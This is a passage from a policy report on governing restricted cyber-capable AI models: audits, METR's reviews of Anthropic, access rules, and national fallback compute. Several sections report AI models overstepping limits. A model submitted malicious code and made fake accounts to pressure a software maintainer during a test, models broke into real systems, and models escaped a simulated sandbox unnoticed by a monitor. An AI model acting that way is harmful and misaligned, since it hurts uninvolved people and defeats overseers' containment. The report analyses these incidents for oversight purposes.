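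### Private auditors and METR's reviews of Anthropic

Governments could also let private firms do much of this work and regulate the firms. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits in which independent experts check a developer's safety and security claims against confidential evidence. The auditors would interview staff and examine the whole company, including areas that testing a finished model reveals little about, such as how the company protects its weights, how it uses models internally and how its managers make safety decisions.

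The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. The second, which Brundage and colleagues recommend as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more confidential information and relies less on trusting the company's statements. The two highest levels are not yet feasible, and only the top one would let an auditor rule out serious deception by the company. A government that relies on an audit today therefore has to accept that the company might have misled the auditor.

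Public rules would have to deal with auditors' incentives, because a firm that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to judge that developer leniently. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contracts and observe waiting periods when people move between auditing and the AI industry. They also propose a body to supervise the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. Several of the people behind the proposal work for organisations that evaluate AI models, which would gain influence if governments adopted it but would also be restricted by its safeguards.

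Unlike a private auditor, a government tester can use classified knowledge of real attacks and doesn't need the developer's fees. But it is part of a state with its own interests, and a foreign bank supervisor may never see its findings. A private auditor could in principle report to several governments.

METR's recent work at Anthropic shows how much depends on seeing confidential evidence. In August Anthropic published a redacted *Risk Report* (2026) on the dangers its models might pose. One part covered misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developer's or users' intentions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the internal version for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

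They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They judged that the report fell well short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also concluded that Anthropic monitored its models less effectively than the public evidence suggested. A supervisor in another country who had read only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring.

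For that fairly light review, METR relied on Anthropic's report alone. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove passages, and did neither. In November, after much deeper access, METR published a second pair of documents. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

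METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic used its right to redact this time, removing most of the evidence METR had found most informative so that other developers would not see it. METR could still state its main conclusions freely and describe the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, so readers know how much they are taking on trust. Public testers could easily follow the same rule by stating in every published result whether the developer had removed anything that affected the conclusions.

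Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in September and promised outside evaluators such as METR continuing access similar to employees'. He compared them with the supervisors that some regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. Gyges also points to METR's disclosure that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

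Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's authority, since a bank cannot turn its supervisor away. The charge that METR lacks independence is harder to sustain after October, when it published severe criticism of a company that could have vetoed publication. METR says it is funded by donations, but it also accepts free access and computing from the companies it assesses. These cases don't show what would happen if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use. An outside evaluator would then need the backing of a regulator, which the Commission could provide through its powers. METR already gives the AI Office technical assistance.

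### What a test leaves unrepaired

A test result may lead a developer to improve its filters, and a national cyber agency can use it to advise operators on which defences slow the models down. Operators still have to find the money and people to act on that advice, and many of those without access to the model would have preferred to have it.

Results also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and withdraw it automatically when those conditions change. A public tester could do the same by naming the exact version it tested and marking the result as expired when the developer replaces that version. Mythos had four versions between April and November, so an annual report would have been out of date for most of the year.

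### Keeping a model inside the test

A model tested with its safeguards off and with realistic tools can act outside the test, as happened at AISI in July 2026. The institute had given models internet access during cyber tests, as a real attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the models acted against real people unconnected to the test. In the worst case, according to the institute's investigation (AISI, 2026), Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

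AISI, one of the world's most experienced public testers, reported the incident in August and paused its riskiest cyber tests, which are among its most important work. With help from the National Cyber Security Centre, it tightened its controls on internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran, and reviewed their design. On 1 October, after a pause of some weeks, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that most testing could resume.

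Private testers have had similar accidents. Anthropic found four cases in which its models broke into real systems during tests built by an outside partner. The models had been told they had no internet connection, but the partner's test environment had one by mistake. Anthropic's first search, through about 141,000 records, missed one of the four cases. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff came across the missing records while preparing material for METR, an outside reviewer.

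Containment is getting harder as models improve. AISI's December research included a test in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitoring program could see their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Mythos 5.2 escaped unnoticed in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about one run in six. The monitor caught almost all the escapes that required the most complicated steps, which is a good reason to make test environments hard to escape.

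ENISA and the Joint Research Centre will face this problem on a platform that many organisations share. The action plan leaves each participant responsible for its own testing methods, but one participant's mistake could let a model reach systems belonging to other participants or to outsiders. The organisers would do better to run the internet controls and live monitoring themselves and admit only participants who accept both.

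## Rules for granting, reviewing and withdrawing access

No government or international body guarantees anyone access to a restricted model. Developers admit and remove users under their own terms, and their home governments can overrule them. The European Commission has promised guidance on access by the end of 2026, but developers will be free to ignore it. Researchers have proposed giving defenders priority, publishing records of access decisions, and letting public bodies decide which models need vetted users. Agreements between states could offer some protection against another export order, but no state has signed one yet.

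### What a public authority owes and a company does not

Suppose a private developer refuses a power company access to a restricted model. If an EU agency had made that decision, Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights would entitle the company to put its case beforehand, see its file and receive reasons. The company could then challenge the refusal in court. Most democracies hold their own authorities to similar rules. A private developer owes an applicant little beyond what its contract promises. Competition and discrimination law limit its choices but don't normally require it to explain a refusal.

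| | An EU authority | Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Set in law or published guidance | Published for each tier, with wide discretion |
| Reasons | Owed to the applicant | No general duty |
| Notice | A chance to respond before an adverse decision, except in emergencies | Anthropic may end access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies |
| Appeal | A court | A new application to the same company |
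| Record | A file that the applicant may see | Private |

Governments don't always meet this standard either. The US Export Control Reform Act exempts most export-control decisions from the statute people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. The June 2026 order was an unpublished letter that gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply.

An operator that already uses a model most needs notice before losing access, so that it has time to switch to another one. A refused applicant benefits more from being told why. For example, a utility that learns it was turned down for lacking a second login step can fix that in a week and apply again.

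Published terms also tend to be clearer about who is eligible than about what happens once access is granted. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten programmes that give academics access to frontier AI. Nine stated who was eligible, but six did not state how long access lasts, and at least five left open who is liable if something goes wrong. The counts are only a rough guide, because Lavinda used AI models to code the terms and universities differ from power companies. A public body can still use them to decide which terms to check before it builds its incident response around a model.

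Without a record of decisions, outsiders can't check even simple claims about fairness. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), a paper on the consequences for Africa, states that no African organisation belongs to the Mythos programme. Anthropic has not named most members or their countries, so outsiders can't confirm or refute this. Researchers who want to measure the programme's effects have a similar problem. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) used only public models because its researchers had no access to Mythos.

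### The European Blueprint

The European Commission accepts that a developer may have good safety reasons to restrict a model, but objects that developers often don't make clear which criteria they apply or how they decide. It is therefore writing a "European Blueprint for structured access" with ENISA, due in the last quarter of 2026. By early December the Commission did not appear to have published it, and the July action plan remains the best guide to its contents.

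The Blueprint will advise developers on how to admit European organisations to models with advanced cyber abilities. The Commission has promised that it will include:

- criteria for different kinds of applicant, such as EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers, and a way to identify them;
- security conditions that applicants must meet, so that their access does not create undue risk;
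- a common mechanism to speed up access for those who qualify;
- early information from developers about access programmes they are planning;
- a way for organisations that have access to share what they learn;
- measures that the EU will take if a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access.

Early information about security conditions could save the most time. In the spring, the Commission began its talks with Anthropic only after the company had announced Mythos Preview. According to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*, the EU then had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards before ENISA could use the model. If ENISA had known the conditions in advance, it could have done that work before the model came out.

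The common mechanism would especially help smaller applicants, such as a regional hospital group with no office in San Francisco and no contacts at Anthropic. If a European body had already confirmed the group's identity and security, a developer would have less to check. The Commission has not said who would run the mechanism or whether developers would have to accept its checks.

Compliance with the European Commission's new cybersecurity action plan will almost certainly be voluntary. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges* confirms that the plan creates no new legal duties. The Record calls the Blueprint the plan's most significant measure but notes that the plan as a whole has no legal force.

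Developers have one incentive to follow the Blueprint. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI mentions staged access as an example of a safety measure, and the Commission wants the Blueprint to support the Code. A developer could therefore cite its use of the Blueprint as evidence that it manages risk properly. But this gives developers a reason to be cautious, not to give Europeans access, since a developer that lets in only American companies has also staged its access.

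The measures for a sudden withdrawal of access will be hard to write, because the EU can't order a foreign government to restore a service. It can warn operators, help them move to another model, pass on findings from those who still have access, and negotiate. Operators would gain most from a plan that set out in advance which substitute to use and who decides when to switch, because it would be too late to start looking for a substitute after the cut-off.

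### Giving defenders access ahead of attackers

In May 2025, eleven months before Project Glasswing, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank, proposed "differential access", a method for choosing who gets a model that is dangerous if misused. Ee and Kraprayoon (2026) explain in *Beyond Glasswing* that the name refers to the gap between defenders and attackers, which society should try to make as large as possible.

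Under the proposal, a developer first rates the model's cyber skill on a scale from 0, for no skill, to 6, for the skill of a well-resourced state. If the model's skill varies by task, the highest rating counts. The developer then sets a specific goal, such as fewer flaws in widely used open-source software, and looks for defenders who can achieve it.

It judges each defender on criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much damage society would suffer if somebody broke into the organisation. Maturity is how securely the organisation works and how well it could use the model. Companies that make operating systems score high on both. Many power and water companies are critical but not mature, while independent security researchers are often mature but less critical. The institute would serve the first two groups before the researchers, who would probably also be among the first to lose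 access if a model suddenly became much more capable.

The result is one of three policies. "Promote access" means opening a lower-risk model widely and helping defenders adopt it. "Manage access" means admitting vetted users in tiers. "Deny by default" is for the most dangerous models and means admitting only a few defenders.

The institute also sketched four schemes that apply these policies:

- Developers give start-ups and security vendors early access so that they can build tools for infrastructure operators.
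- Many vetted researchers get access to abilities such as exploit writing, under monitoring.
- A small group of major software and security companies repairs shared software.
- A government or developer keeps the model to itself and uses it to test other organisations' defences for them.

Project Glasswing looks much like the third of these. Ee and Kraprayoon note that the 2025 proposal had named Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation as possible members, and all three became partners. But they argue that a head start is wasted unless somebody turns the model into tools that hospitals and utilities can use. At a water company, for example, staff have to supervise the tool and make sure it doesn't interrupt the supply.

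Ee and Kraprayoon want governments to pay for this. Their example is a programme of more than $40 million at ARPA-H, an American health research agency, to build tools that find and repair flaws in hospital equipment. One of its teams is building full-scale digital copies of hospitals to test the tools on. Governments could also promise to buy tools that meet a set standard, and could send engineers to work inside organisations that can't hire their own. They concede that even when restricted access works, it delays useful products, makes developers' claims harder to verify, and divides organisations sharply into those with access and those without.

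A later variant gives the US government a larger part in choosing partners. IAPS's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access* argues that developers choose partners without seeing the whole threat, whereas the government has classified intelligence. It adds that federal agencies and infrastructure operators seem less involved in the developers' programmes than large technology companies. This is a good argument for American operators, but the same change would give a foreign government more say over a European or African utility's access. A similar scheme for such a utility would need its own government to take part in the selection.

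### A water utility, from application to revocation

A utility that supplies 300,000 people and employs one security technician would have good reason to ask whether an intruder could get from its office computers to its pumps. The institute reviewed five well-known attacks on infrastructure, including the 2021 attack on the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline, and judged configuration mistakes to be the main problem in all of them. Five chosen cases can't show how common such mistakes are, but a utility can usually correct them without waiting for a manufacturer's patch.

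Using the institute's method, the case might go like this:

1. The developer rates the model at level 5, the skill of a moderately resourced state, and decides to admit only vetted users.
2. The utility applies. It names the people who would use the model and the one task they need it for.
3. The developer, or an independent body that acts for it, checks the utility's legal status, security and staff. The utility has nobody to watch its systems at night and no record of handling incidents, so it does not meet the minimum for direct access.
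4. The developer admits the security firm that already works for the utility. The firm looks for routes to the pumps and gives the utility a list of connections to close.
5. The firm's staff sign in with physical keys. The developer records when they use the model, how much and with which tools, while the firm tries to keep network plans and customer data out of those records.
6. Access ends when the work is done. If the firm needs longer, it applies again and the developer repeats the checks.
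7. One night the firm's account starts to probe a port in another country. The developer suspends it within minutes and later finds that somebody stole a key.

The weak point of any scheme that requires good security from its users is that the organisations that most need help are the least likely to qualify, as the refusal in step 3 shows. Going through a security firm solves this only if the utility has one and can pay it. Otherwise, the institute's fourth scheme would suit the utility better, because a public agency could run the test and give it the results.

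Step 7 shows why withdrawal needs its own rules. The developer was right to suspend access before investigating, but the utility has lost its scans despite doing nothing wrong. If the developer followed the practice of a public authority, it would immediately tell the firm the reason, set a date for a decision, and have someone who had not ordered the suspension review it. A contract could also promise the utility a weaker model during the suspension.

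### Publishing who decides

In that example, the utility would want to know who at the developer can restore its access. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) call for every frontier developer to answer such questions publicly. They focus mainly on decisions to train a model, release it or let it act on its own, but their method would also work for decisions about users.

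Under one proposal, developers would publish who holds each power and keep a record of every important decision. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, whether anyone could still reverse the decision, and what happened afterwards. A supervisor would read the full record. The public would get a summary that named the person who decided but not those who objected, so that junior staff could disagree safely. A developer could withhold details only for a stated reason and period.

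A public register of access decisions could give the number of applications, refusals and withdrawals by country and sector, and the time each decision took. It should not name every user, because attackers would then know whose accounts to steal. Rosenbacke and colleagues consider the number of decisions that changed after a challenge especially informative. If a developer refused 400 organisations and never reversed a decision, its review process would probably be a formality.

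A register like this would let outsiders see whether African applicants fail more often than European ones, or whether security firms that compete with a developer's partners wait longer, but it would not give anyone access. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a record achieves little unless it can lead to a correction or a penalty, and they expect contracts and then laws to follow. They start with publication because one company can publish next week without waiting for its rivals.

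Nearly all of the fifty older safeguards cited in support of this, such as the referee in football and the second signature on a document, began as a single rule. That is encouraging, but a list of established safeguards probably leaves out the single rules that led nowhere. Anthropic published its admission criteria after critics complained, which is better evidence that a developer will take a first step under pressure.

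### Access tiers set by a public body

A month before *Who Can Say No?*, Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, proposed taking part of the decision away from developers. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would sort AI systems into three tiers:

| Tier | Meant for | Who may use it | Published weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | Teaching and general knowledge of AI | Anyone, even anonymously | Yes |
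| Exploration | Research, development and business | Users who register or prove their identity, as ability rises | Sometimes |
| Frontier | The most capable systems and those with the gravest possible consequences | Vetted organisations, with full records | No |

The body would assess a system's ability, how independently it acts, how serious its field of use is, and its purpose and safety record. The strictest result would decide the tier. For example, a model of middling ability might go into the frontier tier just because it can run for long periods without supervision.

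This would give applicants one set of published criteria instead of a different set for each company, and a body other than the seller would apply them. A developer could no longer place a model in a restricted programme, or remove it, purely for commercial reasons. But the tiers establish which systems need vetted users and give much less guidance on which users should pass. Toh and Jain mention legitimate need, responsibility, safeguards and the consequences of misuse. Anthropic already considers similar factors, so a utility that was refused access might still not understand why.

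Letting the strictest result decide a system's tier could also hurt defenders. Toh and Jain would put any system meant for operating critical infrastructure into the frontier tier, however modest its ability, so a small model that helps run a water plant would need the same controls as Mythos. The rule makes sense for a model that can open valves, but a regulator would have to exempt tools that only read logs and raise alarms, or small utilities would struggle to get them.

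Published weights are the larger problem. Toh and Jain would ban publishing the weights of any frontier system. In support, they cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from a large open-weight model for less than $200 in computing. But Moonshot has already published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5 in attacks on simulated networks. A ban on further releases would need China's agreement. Without that agreement, the tiers would mainly restrict people who follow the rules.

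### Agreements between states

None of these schemes would stop a government from ordering a developer to cut off foreigners. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want dependent states to negotiate guarantees like those that cover supplies of energy and defence equipment. A producer state would publish its grounds for restricting a model, consult its allies first and offer a remedy if it broke its promise. National cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders in allied countries would keep their access even if everyone else lost it.

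Of these terms, an exemption for defenders would have made the most difference in June, because Anthropic's partners in allied countries could have kept using Mythos 5 and the company would not have had to withdraw its offer to ENISA. It would also be the easiest to prepare, since the two governments could agree on a list of organisations in advance and the developer could mark those accounts. Without such a list, officials had to make exceptions afterwards, and they began with American organisations.

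Prior consultation would require more of the US government. The Commerce Department sent its June letter without review by other US departments, so a promise to consult allies would commit it to consulting foreign governments when it had not consulted even the rest of its own. A workable rule might let the department suspend access immediately for a few days but require it to give allies its reasons before extending the suspension.

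Dependent states have something to offer in return for access. Woodward and Rogoyski point to the growing income that American developers earn abroad, in addition to these states' hold on parts of the chip supply chain. Dependent states could also argue that the US should be consistent, since its government demands uninterrupted service from its own AI suppliers.

Joint purchasing is a more modest way to gain bargaining power. The Commission will explore with member states whether they could buy access to frontier models together. A single buyer for hundreds of hospitals could ask for notice before access is withdrawn and time to change supplier, terms one hospital would rarely get. But even a large buyer has limited power, as the US Defense Department found in its dispute with Anthropic, and no contract lets a developer ignore an export order.

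A standing forum might settle disputes earlier. The German Marshall Fund proposes a transatlantic working group on frontier AI, because international export-control groups need consensus and update their lists too slowly. The group could build on a US–EU trade framework in which the two sides committed to pursuing mutual recognition in cybersecurity, though that commitment does not cover access to models. The group would at least give European officials somebody to call within hours of an order, but it could not overrule the Commerce Department.

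At the G7 summit in France in June, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had lunch with the leaders of the seven governments. The German Marshall Fund reports that the three companies asked for an American-led coalition with binding rules on frontier AI, including rules for access. However, the United States had just issued an order that cut off its allies, and the governments do not appear to have committed to such a coalition.

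On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue when it chairs the G20 in 2027. According to the Prime Minister's Office, it would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. None of these would commit anyone to granting access, although earlier disclosure would help defenders without access prepare. The G20's advantage is that its members include both the United States and China, as well as South Africa and the African Union, but such a broad group will find it harder to agree on anything precise.

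| Measure | Who stands behind it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Blueprint | European Commission and ENISA | Commitment to publish guidance by the end of the year; not binding on developers |
| Joint purchasing | European Commission | Commitment to explore it |
| US–EU mutual recognition in cybersecurity | Both governments | Commitment to pursue an agreement; does not cover access to models |
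| Published grounds, consultation, exemptions and remedies | Woodward and Rogoyski | Proposal by researchers |
| Transatlantic working group | German Marshall Fund | Proposal by a think tank |
| American-led coalition | Three AI companies | Request to the G7 |
| Manchester Compact | British government | Proposal for the G20 in 2027 |

The firmest promises about access so far are those Anthropic made to the US government when the June order ended, such as earlier testing of its models. The US government has not made a comparable promise to any dependent state that the state's defenders will keep their access.

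Guarantees among allies would also leave out most countries. The paper on Africa argues that a government in Nairobi or Pretoria can do nothing to change its exclusion from the Mythos programme. That was a fair description in June, but African security teams have been able to apply since October. Anthropic does not publish which countries' applicants it accepts. An exemption based on an organisation's work, such as running a hospital, would reach more of the people at risk than one based on military alliances.

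### Whether wider access means more leaks and misuse

Every additional user is another account that a criminal could steal. Suppose that each organisation has a 1 per cent chance per year of losing control of its access, independently of the others. With 50 organisations, the chance that at least one loses control in a year is 1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 40 per cent. With 200 organisations it is 87 per cent, and with 1,000 it is almost certain. The 1 per cent is invented, but the risk also rises with the number of organisations for any similar figure.

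The calculation supports the objection, but it also shows that a short list offers limited safety. Outsiders reportedly got into Mythos Preview when only about fifty organisations were meant to have access. A developer that expects unauthorised people to get into some accounts has to detect this quickly and shut those accounts off. Adding users means more accounts to monitor and brings in organisations with weaker security.

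Stolen weights would be far worse, because nobody could recall them. Wider access adds little to the risk of theft as long as users send requests to the developer's servers and never receive the weights. Guarantees that required a developer to place copies of its weights in other countries would increase that risk, since each copy would need protection against state-sponsored thieves.

The proposed safeguards work well against some forms of misuse and badly against others. Physical keys and approved workstations prevent most password theft. Time limits keep forgotten accounts from staying open for years. If a security firm or public agency runs the model for several utilities, the developer has fewer accounts to watch. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) presents OpenAI's programme as a middle way between access for a small closed group and general release. The programme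 was already growing to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams before it had its present tiers.

A dishonest insider is harder to catch, because an authorised test and a real attack can look the same. The developer could tell them apart more easily if it saw everything the user typed, but a bank, for example, has good reasons not to show an American company a map of its network. Encryption methods that let a monitor analyse patterns without reading the data might ease this conflict. Developers also have a commercial reason to monitor less, since customers may prefer a rival that records less. The Blueprint could set out a common minimum for monitoring, which would weaken that incentive if the main developers adopted it.

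Delaying access also has risks. The R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* argues that banks, hospitals and utilities stay exposed for longer the later they get the best tools, while attackers carry on regardless. This argument is most convincing once an open-weight model can do similar work. After Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, refusing Mythos 5 to a vetted hospital no longer kept the ability to attack networks out of criminal hands. The case for restricting access is stronger in the first months after a new model appears, and for abilities such as exploit writing where open-weight models may still be behind, so starting with a small group is reasonable in those cases.

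The objection is much weaker against fair procedure. A developer can publish its criteria, explain refusals and allow independent review of them without admitting more users. Detailed criteria might help an impostor write a better application, so the developer can keep its fraud detection methods secret. Advance notice of withdrawal also needs an exception, because a thief who knows when an account will close can keep using it until then. In an emergency, the developer should cut access first and give its reasons within days. When there is no emergency, such as when it retires a model or changes its terms, the developer has no security reason to withhold notice from a hospital that depends on the model.

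## Models that public bodies can run themselves

A government can buy the hardware to run one copy of a strong open-weight model for a few million dollars. Training a frontier model costs far more, because the research behind it costs billions and the next version requires further research spending. Most states can therefore afford a fallback that no foreign government can switch off remotely, though it will usually be some months behind the best closed models and will run on imported chips.

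### The cost of training and the cost of running

Woodward and Rogoyski wrote in August 2026 that training a frontier model cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and cited projections of one to three billion dollars by late 2027. They took these figures partly from a consultancy's website, so they need checking against newer evidence.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The figure includes the later stages of training, as *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes on the discussion forum LessWrong.

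Epoch AI uses a formula to turn operations into money:

cost = operations ÷ (peak speed × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

It uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second per chip. If the chips achieve 40 per cent of that speed and rent for $2 an hour each, 10<sup>26</sup> operations take about 70 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million. At 30 per cent and $3 an hour, the cost is about $280 million.

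The strongest models may cost more, since Kaplan's statement covers only "most" models. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov says he thinks Mythos and Fable could be exceptions. He considers 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations for Fable 5, which would cost about $420 million on the first set of assumptions. For a larger model that Anthropic has put off training until January 2027, he guesses 1.5 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, or about $2.1 billion. These are an outsider's guesses, and newer chips do more work per dollar. Still, they suggest that Woodward and Rogoyski's ranges are about right for the largest models and too high for many of the others.

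The final training run is also the smaller part of the cost. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with only about a tenth of that going to the final runs of models it released. The rest went to experiments, generating training data and other research. A follower that learns from the leaders what works can skip many of those experiments, so a state could copy last year's model without spending the full amount. To overtake the leaders, it would have to spend much more and keep spending. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, though that includes serving customers.

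Instead of running an open-weight model unchanged, a state could train it further, which would cost less than training one from nothing. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that developers first train a model to predict text, then use reinforcement learning to teach it skills such as writing code. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) were almost equally good at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of ability, so the later training seems to have made most of the difference. Matching Anthropic's gains would probably cost a state much more than adapting a model to a national language.

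| What the money buys | Estimate | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| Final training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations | About $140 million to $280 million | Calculation above, with Epoch AI's formula |
| All of Anthropic's model training in one year | $4.1 billion | Epoch AI, from press reports, for 2025 |
| Adapting an open-weight model to a national language or field | Under $10 million per model | Woodward and Rogoyski, August 2026 |
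| Domestic computing to run models for government and infrastructure | Tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars | Woodward and Rogoyski, August 2026 |
| Testing models and training staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Woodward and Rogoyski, August 2026 |

The last three estimates are rough orders of magnitude, but they differ so much from the cost of staying at the frontier that more accurate ones would not change the conclusion.

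### What a working fallback needs

In a hypothetical small country, the cyber agency uses a closed American model and wants thirty hospitals, grid companies and water utilities to keep working if the service stops, so it chooses Kimi K3 as a backup.

Storing the weights is the easy part. They take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to AMD, so they fit on an ordinary hard drive. The agency keeps copies at two sites and checks that nobody has altered them. It also needs software to run the model. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that Moonshot has published some of this software, including tools for running AI agents on a large scale.

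According to Hyperstack, a cloud company, Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators (the specialised chips that run AI models) because a model this large runs more efficiently when many chips share fast connections. The model can run on fewer chips. AMD ran a copy on eight of its own without trying for top speed, and NVIDIA documents installations with 16 to 48.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per accelerator. At that price, 64 accelerators cost about $2 million to $3 million. They draw roughly 100 kilowatts. A small buyer will probably pay more per accelerator, and a second site doubles the total cost.

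Whether 64 are enough depends on the work. AISI allows a model up to 100 million tokens for one attempt on its simulated networks. If each of the thirty operators ran one test of that size on the same day, the machines would have to handle about 35,000 tokens per second. The agency should measure how much its installation can handle before promising anyone capacity. It could also decide in advance who goes first, so that a hospital under attack doesn't wait behind a routine code review.

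Staff may cost more than hardware. Somebody has to keep the servers running at night, test each new version, help operators use the results, and limit what the model can access. Moonshot warns in its release notes that Kimi K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous, which is a serious problem if the model can control a water pump. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend narrow credentials, separated networks, permissions that staff can revoke, and enough monitoring to notice a process that is out of control.

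None of this helps much if nobody has tried the switch. A rehearsal could go like this:

1. The agency blocks its own access to the American service for a day.
2. The operators' software sends its requests to the domestic servers. This is quick only if somebody has already arranged for the address and access key to be the only things that change.
3. Staff repeat tasks whose correct answers they know, such as finding a flaw they have already repaired.
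4. They list what the fallback did badly and decide whether to postpone that work, give it to people or send it to another supplier.
5. They restore the normal service, fix what went wrong, and repeat the exercise whenever either model changes.

Woodward and Rogoyski also recommend that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, in addition to the open-weight fallback. The second supplier matters because most cut-offs will probably resemble the one in June, when the order covered two models from one company and GPT-5.5 kept working. The domestic copy of the open-weight model is for the rarer case in which the US government restricts several companies at once.

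Renting an open-weight model on someone else's servers is cheaper than running it in-house, but gives less protection against losing access. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers in July because it ran short of computing power, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. If an order shut off the main American models, thousands of companies would turn to the same few hosts at the same time.

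### National and European programmes

Governments are spending large sums on domestic AI, but almost all of it still depends on American suppliers. The CNAS index, as Woodward and Rogoyski summarise it, found that about 70 per cent of the projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. Building a national data centre with American chips mostly shifts the dependence to another layer of the technology.

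| Programme, as of August 2026 | Money | Capacity | What still comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: InvestAI | Target of €200 billion | Four to five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 processors each | Chips |
| UK: public computing, hardware and Sovereign AI Unit | £2 billion for public computing by 2030; £1.1 billion hardware plan; £500 million to back domestic firms | 21 exaFLOPS, up from about 2 a year earlier | Frontier models |
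| United Arab Emirates: Falcon models and data centres | About $148 billion at home and abroad since early 2024 | Framework for a five-gigawatt campus | Chips and much of the expertise, under US export conditions |

(One exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations per second.)

If the EU completes its planned sites, it will have enough hardware to train a frontier model. On the assumptions used above, 100,000 AI chips could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about a month. It would be harder to pay for years of experiments and to hire people who have trained such models before. Each training run would also be more expensive than in the US, because European industrial electricity costs about twice as much. Meanwhile, the leading companies keep building. The American company SpaceXAI already has some 550,000 AI chips at a single site.

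*A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by a group of independent experts and covering developments up to early September, weighs the same choice between a European frontier project and guaranteed access to foreign models. It concentrates on access because the project would be so expensive. Anthropic's December figures weaken that argument a little, since the final training run may cost less than many people assumed, but they do not change the cost of the research.

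The Finnish MEP Aura Salla told the European Parliament in July that Europe's dependence "is not primarily about AI models" and lies in the infrastructure they run on (Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*). Salla is right that buying chips leaves Europe exposed, but a ban on chip exports would take effect more slowly than the loss of a closed model. An order can stop a closed model within hours, whereas a chip ban only prevents a country from replacing or adding to its machines. The installed ones keep running, which gives its government years to react.

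Britain's programme is mostly for running, testing and adapting models. The government set out to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030, and £750 million of the hardware plan will go towards a national supercomputer planned for that year. A consortium of British firms is building an open-weight national model on the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol and plans to release it in late 2026. Isambard-AI draws about 5 megawatts, a small fraction of what a frontier training cluster needs. Britain has committed £2 billion to public computing by 2030, which is less than Anthropic spends on computing each month at its third-quarter rate.

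Isambard-AI appears to have ample capacity as a fallback, since five megawatts is enough electricity for about fifty groups of 64 accelerators. But researchers already use the machine, so Britain would have to reserve part of it or agree beforehand who has to stop work during a cut-off.

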